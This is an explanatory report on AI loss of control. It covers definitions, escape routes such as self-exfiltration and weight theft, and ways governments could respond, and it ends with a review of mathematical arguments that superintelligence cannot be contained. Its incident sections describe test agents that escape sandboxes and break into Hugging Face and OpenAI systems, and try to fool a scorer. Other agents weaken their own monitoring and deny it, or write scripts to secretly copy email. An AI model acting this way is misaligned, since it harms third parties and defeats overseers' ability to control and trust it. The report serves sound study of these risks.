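# When a powerful AI system is beyond its developer's control: what governments can do, and why experts may judge control impossible

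## What does it mean for an AI system to escape control?

Loss of control means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts while no person or organisation can direct or stop it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, traces the idea to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing later cited. California and the European Union now name loss of control in their rules for AI developers, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Experts disagree about how likely it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that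 monitoring will catch the danger first.

### Weights, compute, agents and test environments

The systems at issue are general-purpose systems that can write text, produce computer code and operate software. Each is built around a model, a very large network of simple calculating units. The model's *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Developers train the model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through the network and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished model is a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for it.

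But a file can't do anything without *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the power and software to run them. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Running a finished copy takes far fewer, so a thief or an enthusiast who could never have built a model may still be able to use one.

An *agent* is a model with tools that let it act on computers over many steps. Unlike a plain chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can run code, open accounts, send messages or make payments, depending on what its operators allow. Developers usually try agents out in a test environment first, commonly a *sandbox*, which is a walled-off computer system where the agent might have no internet connection and no permission to change certain files. But an agent whose job is to act in the outside world cannot do that job inside a sandbox.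 Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it once was of how a model will behave in real use.

### Why not just switch it off?

Switching off a model is a sensible answer when its developer keeps it private. Users of such a model have no copy of it and can only send requests over the internet to machines that the developer owns or rents. The company can stop replying, cancel the passwords that an agent has been using, end the programs on its servers or, if the software does not respond, cut the power. Models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, as Vox pointed out in an article on the problem, so no single switch would turn them off. But one organisation has authority over all those machines and knows where they are.

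If a copy of the weights is running on a machine outside the developer's organisation, the developer can't turn it off directly. The copy would keep running even if the developer shut down all its own servers, because it doesn't depend on the original. Whoever controls the machine can still turn the copy off, but that person may not know what the machine is doing, may live in a country whose courts disregard the developer, or may like having the model. A thousand copies could be under the control of a thousand different people, and missing one can undo the whole effort to shut them down, since a single surviving copy is enough to recreate the others.

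### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". This definition excludes a model that has only changed hands, because the new holder controls it, and a model that people can easily bring back under control.

The same publication's glossary has a slightly different wording, under which there is "no clear path to regaining control". Suppose a government could certainly stop a system, but only by shutting down every data centre in the country for a month. This would meet the main definition because regaining control would be extremely costly, but it would arguably not meet the glossary's because the path is clear. Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on the main wording. A government needs a plan for carrying out an extremely costly recovery,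 but if recovery is impossible, only the work it did beforehand is useful.

The American research organisation RAND has published a broader definition. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) defines a loss-of-control event as any case in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that their developers or users did not intend. He calls the system responsible a "rogue AI". The definition does not depend on how hard it is to regain control, although the paper deals only with catastrophic cases.

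Suppose a company sets an agent to tidy up some software inside a sandbox. The agent finds a gap in the sandbox, rents a small server with a password it found, and continues there because the work goes faster. Nobody intended this, and for six hours nobody can direct the agent. In the morning an engineer notices the bill, cancels the password and deletes the server. This would be a loss-of-control event by Vermeer's definition but not by that of Bengio and colleagues, because regaining control took one engineer only part of a morning.

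Read strictly, Vermeer's wording in turn leaves out a case that the narrower-looking definition includes. If somebody builds an agent to evade everyone, including its developer, and it succeeds, it is doing exactly what its developer intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a deliberate human decision to release a highly agentic system among the ways of losing control.

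The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not require the loss to be lasting. Stix and colleagues reviewed the field and found no consensus on a definition, so they proposed degrees of loss of control. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). *Deviation* covers events that do some harm but fall below the economic threshold that American agencies use for a national-level event. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example.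 They warn that the boundaries are inexact. Gruetzemacher notes that people might lose control permanently but survive in a marginal role, which is hard to classify under this scheme.

The dividing line is often whether people can still recover control. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, rates loss-of-control events on a five-level severity scale. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, a co-author of the scale, said an event moves from level three to level four when people may no longer be able to reverse what is happening.

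Stix and colleagues argue that if one phrase covers both a minor engineering problem and the end of human government, officials will hear false alarms and then miss the early signs of something serious. It is clearer to keep "loss of control" for the meaning that Bengio and colleagues give it, and to use *control incident* for the lesser event in which an agent, without being told to, takes a significant action that breaches its task or its overseers' limits. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are control incidents. An *escaped system* is a capable AI system that no single developer can stop. It may be harmless, and someone else may have firm control of it.

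### Four routes out

Most people picture a model escaping by copying itself to outside machines. An agent would have to gain access to its own weights, move a very large file to an outside machine, find compute to run on, and keep that compute despite attempts to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that models could not reliably manage key steps, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing power. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining compute and unevenly on the rest. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented to it as its own weights to new servers when it had the chance. This evidence has aged quickly. The two models in the British tests are well behind those of late 2026, so the results show what was already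 possible but are little help in judging the current limit.

Who could stop such a system depends on how long ago it escaped. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", during which the system runs independently but still relies on computers that investigators can identify. In that window, the developer can trace the copy and the company hosting it can delete it, and they may need to reach only one account. Once the system has spread, hosting companies, network operators and governments in every country where it runs have to reach every machine with a working copy.

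A model can also be stolen without doing anything itself. Someone can break into the developer's network and copy the model's weights, or an employee can take them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. A thief can remove the model's safeguards and has no reputation or licence to lose. The developer can do nothing more about the stolen copy, but the thief can turn it off, and so can the police in the country where it runs, if they find the machines and are willing to seize them. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, the people who control the machines also ordered the theft, so other states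 have to pressure that government or act against its hardware.

Many developers deliberately publish their models' weights. These *open-weight models* let researchers and small companies study and adapt systems they couldn't afford to build. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that, in early 2026, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best private ones. Publication is irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, alter it and share it. The developer also can't make anyone install a fix. Before release, the developer or a regulator with authority over it could prevent all this with a single decision. Afterwards, a government would have to either remove every copy, which is hopeless for a popular model, or restrict access to the chips needed to run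 it. Restricting chips is more promising for the largest models, because a stored copy does nothing until someone finds the chips to run it.

In the last route, the system stays in a known location, but people come to depend on it so heavily that no one will turn it off. Gruetzemacher calls this "slow capture": over years, organisations hand over more of their work, staff lose the skills to take it back, and oversight decays. Bengio and colleagues call it passive loss of control, as distinct from active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight. There is some evidence for the loss of skills. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. That is far less serious than a society being unable to run its power grid by hand, and one study of one skill cannot show that the rest of the process would follow.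 The developer and the government could still switch the system off, but they would need a substitute, such as trained staff or older software, and the agreement of everyone whose hospital or payroll would stop in the meantime.

Much of the debate about loss of control concerns whether AI systems will turn against their overseers. Bengio and colleagues say active loss of control would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Only the first of the four routes depends on that propensity. A developer can lose control of an entirely obedient model if someone steals it, if it is released publicly, or if a long series of sensible purchasing decisions makes people dependent on it.

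### Three families of response

*Containment* means stopping an escaped system from spreading or acting by cutting it off from hardware, networks or power. For example, an electricity company could contain copies of the system by disconnecting the data centre where they are running. Because containment does not destroy the system, Gruetzemacher distinguishes it from *neutralization*, the removal of the remaining copies. If containment is lifted before those copies are removed, the system can spread and act again.

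*Confrontation* means attacking the system, or the infrastructure it runs on, and accepting widespread damage to others. The standard example is a state detonating a nuclear warhead in space so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics on the ground.

*Accommodation* means leaving the system in existence and limiting its harm by hardening society, bargaining with the system or tolerating it. A government might, for instance, let a dangerous published model circulate and pay for hospitals and banks to strengthen their computer security. Accommodation also includes attempts to deter, coerce or persuade a rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these methods are likely to be critical to an overall strategy, but his paper sets them aside.

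Writers draw these borders differently. Gruetzemacher's "containment" ranges from extra monitoring to shutting down power and production, with catastrophic consequences. The most extreme of these measures count as confrontation in the sense above, which differs from containment in how much it harms people who have nothing to do with the system.

How a system escaped control considerably narrows a government's options. If a stolen model runs only on one gang's servers, the servers can be located, and containment may take little more than a police raid. A published model has lawful users in many countries, and containing it would mean taking property from people who have done nothing wrong, so some accommodation is hard to avoid. If a society has come to depend on the system, even an orderly shutdown harms the government's own citizens, causing the kind of damage that would otherwise count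 as confrontation.

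## How close have real incidents come?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI noticed only after the attack ended. The incident fell short of loss of control because the models were running on OpenAI's machines, and the company could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. Both OpenAI and outside investigators have published long accounts of the incident.

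### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to break in. To prove it had succeeded, each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that the target program protects. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it ran the models without the filters that stop its public products from doing high-risk cyber work, because it wanted to measure their full abilities. The agents could write and run code and install software from an internal package service. They had no permission to use the internet or communicate with each other. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, was responsible for most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

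The trouble had begun two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach because of a mistake by OpenAI. The agent tried to force its way onto the internet through the package service. On 12 May another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI saw part of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the package service down. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the service, blocked the weaknesses they had used, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

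The repair held for about a day. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same service and set up a new message board inside it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the fullest account of what they did there in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent acted as an organiser and, while it was active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

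Many of these agents had an impossible task because the weakness they were supposed to use did not allow a break-in. Within hours the group had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained flag, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. On 11 July that work led them to Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to evade, so they could have handed in the flags they already had.

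About 700 agents joined the attack. They used passwords and access keys that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online, and exploited flaws in the company's software. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to other internal systems. California later estimated that the attack took up two weeks of work for Hugging Face's security team.

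OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

A second intrusion, this time into OpenAI's own systems, finally alerted the company. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found signing keys that the earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator rights, took control of a group of cloud machines, and obtained access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's passwords. A monitoring tool flagged the activity that day. On 20 July, staff linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion, stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts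 that the agents had created. The company told the public on 21 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every job using the research model's family, but it found one more on 29 July.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth of them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which were far too long for them to read, and relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. They looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. That intrusion is the part of the incident most relevant to whether a developer can lose the power to stop its models, and the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of it.

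### The other incidents of 2026

In a simpler failure, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accidentally connected test systems to the internet. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes three resulting breaches, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to attack a fictional company but reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the malicious package had run on 15 systems and that the faulty tests went back to April, so up to about three months passed before the public was told. Anthropic later added a fourth case, in which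 an early version of Opus 4.6 got into an outside system and read a user's personal information after its own attempts to abort had failed.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access in 122 test runs in July 2026, with the models' safeguards off. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, or about one run in twelve. The count excludes going online itself but includes social engineering, meaning attempts to get something by deceiving people. Hindustan Times reported that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One run can include several actions, so the split doesn't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves eight times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

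In June an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic inquiry into whether the agent had reached other government systems, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian article based on reporting by the magazine *Science Focus*. The article is too indirect a source to establish how much the agent read or what its task allowed. News of intrusions into Australian government sites came out only after the Hugging Face affair, according to 韓's *OpenAI被指隱瞞80宗事故 遭加州控告漠視公眾安全*. This implies a delay of at least three weeks.

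Long delays in discovering or disclosing incidents were common. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had seen some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published their findings (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). It then set up a framework for reporting such events and released six cases under it (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). In October it released four more, including two that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks,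 and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

The event that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened, was much smaller, and odder. During training, the company had asked an unreleased model to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the system condensed the conversation into a summary to save space. The agent then started looking for a script about vehicle costs that the user had never mentioned. When it found none, it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address, and in its reasoning it called the recipient an "attacker" (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*). It carried on even after it had seen the real task. The agent never ran the scripts, and no email went out. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour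 came from training models to resist prompt injection, a trick in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many such events there have been. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of the cases public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that every major AI laboratory has run into the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He described most of the cases as low-level events with limited impact. Both sides may be describing the same 80 events, since a lawyer can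 call an event a loss of control even if an engineer ended it in minutes.

Counts of public reports are weak evidence of how often AI agents misbehave. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The rise could reflect more incidents or more attention from journalists after the Hugging Face incident. The counts also depend on which companies publish reports. Of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's own documents and three from OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often.

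### Could any of these systems have survived a shutdown?

None of these accounts describes a system that had a copy of its own weights and ran on hardware no one had given it. At Hugging Face, the agents took passwords, code and data and ran commands on other companies' machines, but the model choosing those commands stayed at OpenAI. A small program on the captured servers checked for new instructions every five seconds, but it would have received none without the agents. Anthropic's models also stayed at Anthropic, although switching off Mythos 5 would not have deleted the malicious package from the systems that had installed it.

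So the developers could still stop their systems but didn't know they needed to. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the company intervened on 20 July. The response was faster on 20 September, when an agent again left its sandbox during training, but staff still took two hours longer to step in, according to California's complaint as reported in Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*. A delay of hours or days is tolerable if the system is still where its developer put it, but it would matter far more if the system were using the time to copy itself elsewhere.

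The older British tests of self-copying skills used weaker models. The July attack gives some evidence about newer models, but nobody designed it as a measurement and it yields no success rate.

Finding compute looks easier than it did in February, when Bengio and colleagues saw rental companies' identity checks as an obstacle. The July agents faced no such checks because they got onto 41 servers with other people's keys instead of renting. However, those servers were set up to deliver datasets, not to run a leading model. Agents had also tried to use computing power for their own purposes before. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed attempts to mine cryptocurrency and to open hidden connections to outside machines.

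The evidence on moving files is limited. The largest single download in OpenAI's account of the attack was 731 megabytes, and the weights of a leading model are hundreds of times larger. Sending out files as large as those weights is also easier to notice, if someone is monitoring the traffic. As for keeping compute, Hugging Face removed the agents within about two and a half days after they first got in. But the keys they had left in OpenAI's package service still worked six days later, for agents running on a different model. If a shutdown stops every running program but leaves stolen keys valid, the next break-in is easier.

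A developer should worry most about agents gaining access to the weights. On 19 July agents had administrator's rights over part of OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI locked down the research model's weights only in the days that followed. Its account of the intrusion does not include any attempt to take them. The agents were trying to pass a test, and a copy of the weights would not have helped. That is some comfort, but a developer can't count on the next group of agents having an equally harmless aim.

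### Careless instructions or a warning?

OpenAI describes the July attack as an unintended by-product of models trying to solve the test. On this reading, the failure was an ordinary one in which people gave a very persistent program a goal, removed its usual safeguards, and did not spell out or enforce the limits they had in mind. The company found that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a very large budget for working on it, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026) in July. He thought it was mapping out what it could do fairly cautiously.

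An experiment in October supports this view. The research company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the supposed source of the problems. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reported that when the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real server and went back to it. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Nobody had told the agents to attack anything, but ordering them never to give up on an impossible task probably made an attack more likely.

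Unclear limits cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, though. METR found agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined it anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent successfully disguised what it was doing, always on a small scale. The agents were deceiving an automated scorer, so this looks more like cheating in an exam than plotting against the company. Still, a model that can deceive a scorer has most of what it needs to deceive a human reviewer. Impossible tasks also arise outside laboratories. OpenAI set one by accident in May, and its customers will do the same whenever they ask for a file that no longer exists.

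Training may also have made the misbehaviour worse. The research model learned some of its habits during the weeks when agents had a working message board and a way onto the internet, and when OpenAI closed the old routes, its agents looked for new ones. If training had rewarded agents for succeeding in these ways, rewriting the instructions for one test would not remove the habit. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Those findings would help settle the dispute more than another count of incidents would.

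Other experts read the events as warnings, and some of them want AI development to slow down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers the July events already significant losses of control and thinks similar ones could easily occur in financial markets. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Russell's label is too strong under the definition used here, since OpenAI regained control within days and the harm was bearable. His concern does not depend on the label, and it is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since a careless instruction can start an attack that nobody notices in time.

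The warning matters most for detection. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who formerly led a team at Anthropic, expects models to become considerably better at concealing their actions within six to twelve months, Denar.mk reported. The July agents were comparatively easy to find, since they left tens of thousands of messages on a service that OpenAI ran, yet the company took eleven days to raise the alarm.

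## Has it been proved that a superintelligent system cannot be contained?

The developers in the 2026 incidents could still stop their agents. Some researchers believe that a sufficiently capable system would make that impossible, and a few say that mathematics proves it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known proof. Its theorem is sound, but it is about whether one procedure can judge every possible program, not whether people can control a particular machine.

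### The halting problem

A computer program is a list of instructions. Some programs finish, or "halt", such as one that adds up a shopping bill, prints the total and stops. Others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt.

Reading a program's instructions is often enough to tell whether it will ever stop, but not always. For example, a program could check the even numbers in turn, starting at 4, and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. Running it may not answer the question either, because a program that has run for a year could still stop the next day.

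In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose there were a checker that could read any program and always correctly answer "stops" or "runs forever". Someone could then write a program, called Contrary, that runs the checker on Contrary's own instructions and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if it answers "runs forever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

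A second checker could judge Contrary correctly, though a customer could write another Contrary to defeat that checker. Turing showed that every checker fails on some program, but he did not show that there is a program nobody could ever understand.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which is a machine smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They generously assume that people have already locked such a machine in a perfectly secure enclosure. To decide whether to let it out, testers need a procedure, called Harm, that takes any program and the data it will receive and always works out correctly whether running it would hurt people. The proof that no such procedure exists has four steps.

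1. Take any program T, with any input, and ask whether it halts. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program that first runs T and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm if T halts, and otherwise causes none.
3. Apply Harm to the new program. If the answer is "harmful", T halts. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
4. Harm has now solved the halting problem for T, and the same trick works for every other program. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

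The same proof would work if the harmful act in step 2 were replaced with any other act, such as printing a password or playing a tune. Henry Gordon Rice had proved the general result in 1953. Rice's theorem is that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. This applies even to simple behaviours. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example that no method can recognise every program that adds one to a number. The theorem covers only what programs do, and not properties such as a program's length, which anyone can check by counting.

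The proof so far concerns arbitrary programs, whereas a superintelligence is a single program. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, so judging the machine means judging every program. They conclude that the "containment problem" has no general solution, where containment means a strategy that blocks a system's harmful actions and allows all others. The theorem does not address whether a system that has already escaped can be cut off.

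The publicity left out this distinction. The Max Planck Society, the German research organisation that employed two of the paper's authors, announced the result under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control of an advanced AI. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and asks for 100% certainty because he thinks partial safety is worthless when extinction is possible. He accepts that people can fully verify a simple system, such as a noughts-and-crosses program.

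He distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do them good.

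The formal part of Yampolskiy's case is small. He proves that explicit control fails by giving the system the order "Disobey!", which it can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. The logic is good, but no human servant could carry out the order either, and a car that couldn't make sense of it could still be stopped with its brakes. He then borrows theorems from other fields. One, by Conant and Ashby, is that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must contain a model of what it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a mind they cannot model. But a farmer can keep a bull in a field without modelling its mind, because a strong fence doesn't have to be the best possible regulator.

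The remaining arguments are informal. Yampolskiy argues that a wiser adviser would have different values from ours, so following its advice would mean handing over control. He quotes dozens of opinions about whether control is possible, and observes that neither side had offered a proof. He also argues that if an AI can resist malicious users, everyone else loses control of it too, and if it can't, those users can do terrible things with it. A bank vault that opens only for three named employees avoids this dilemma, although someone then has to guard the list of names. These arguments could still be right, but they depend on their premises about values and institutions, and the theorems do not strengthen them.

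Yampolskiy's conclusion that control is impossible depends heavily on his demand for certainty. Haider sets a similar standard, defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and also finds it unattainable. No dam or aircraft meets that standard. Yampolskiy himself allows that people could give up some of a system's capability in return for some control, and many governments would consider such a system controlled. He thinks it could be very useful and carry limited risk.

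### Where the inference breaks

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which takes the dangers of AI seriously, published a rebuttal within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers study particular programs. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have proved that an entire operating system does what its designers specified.

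CSER challenged the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, replying that designers could build one that can't. This reply was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now. Companies sell agents largely for their ability to write and run code, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do both. The assumption fairly describes much of what the industry makes, though the industry still chooses to build such systems and no law of computing forces it to.

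*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem and proposes building systems only from parts with proven properties. A simple neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and always halts, so in principle somebody could test it on every possible input. In practice there are too many inputs to test. An input of 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

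Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method, a filter. A second program checks each output before release and substitutes a harmless one if it fails. Every released output then passes the check, provided that both programs halt. An agent may never halt because it runs a model repeatedly, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps. The filter's weak point is that someone has to write a checking program that recognises harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that people could state their safety rules precisely in code. In practice, doing so may be a bigger obstacle than the halting problem.

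Cutting a machine's power does not require predicting what it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a strategy can prevent all harm while letting every harmless action through. A rule of "never run anything" is safe and takes no computing, but it fails their test because it also blocks harmless, useful work. An operator who cuts the power likewise gives up that work to prevent harm. Cutting the power can be difficult in practice, but for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

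### A checker with three answers

A checker can avoid Turing's trap if it is allowed to give up. Suppose developers submit 1,000 programs to a regulator. Unknown to anyone, 900 are harmless and 100 are harmful. The checker answers "safe" or "unsafe" only when it has found a proof, and otherwise answers "cannot tell". Invented but plausible results might look like this:

| | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | "Cannot tell" |
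|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless programs | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| Harmful programs | 0 | 70 | 30 |

If the regulator allows only the programs marked "safe", nothing harmful runs, but the public loses 300 of the 900 harmless programs. If it also allows the "cannot tell" programs, the public gets all 900, along with 30 harmful ones. Rice's theorem means that no checker can empty the last column for every possible set of programs. But better methods would reduce the 330 programs in that column, and so would developers rewriting their programs to make them easier to check.

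Mathematicians have done this on a large scale. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) establishes the longest that a certain kind of very simple program, with only five internal states, can run before it halts. This required deciding whether each of 181,385,789 programs halts. The team used a series of checkers that answered "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Thirteen programs could not be settled by any automatic method and needed individual proofs, but every case is now settled. Alfonseca and colleagues had cited about 40 unresolved programs from this group as a sign of how hard such questions are, and in 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove the answer.

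With six states there are about 33 billion programs to examine, and about 1,214 remain undecided. Discarding those would remove only one program in 27 million, but they include some of the most interesting ones. Whether one of them, nicknamed Antihydra, ever halts depends on an unsolved problem in number theory, and another might be the new record holder. Someone who discarded every "unknown" could therefore discard the program they were looking for. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state answer, though they admit that such predictions have a poor track record.

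### Would a general system ever pass?

Defenders of the impossibility result think a superintelligence would be like Antihydra. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal proofs work only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be restricted in that way. If they are right, a rule that refuses everything in the "cannot tell" column would refuse the systems people want.

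Gumbau Mezquita (2026) develops this reply in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint that answers Melo and colleagues directly. He grants that one fixed, finite system could in principle be checked, but warns that this could take an absurd amount of time. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, around 10 to the power of 44, but no computer could work through them all. He also argues that a general system will keep rewriting itself, and uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safe system will remain safe after its next modification. In his view, a supervising AI wouldn't solve this, because a supervisor able to judge a general system would itself be general and need a supervisor.

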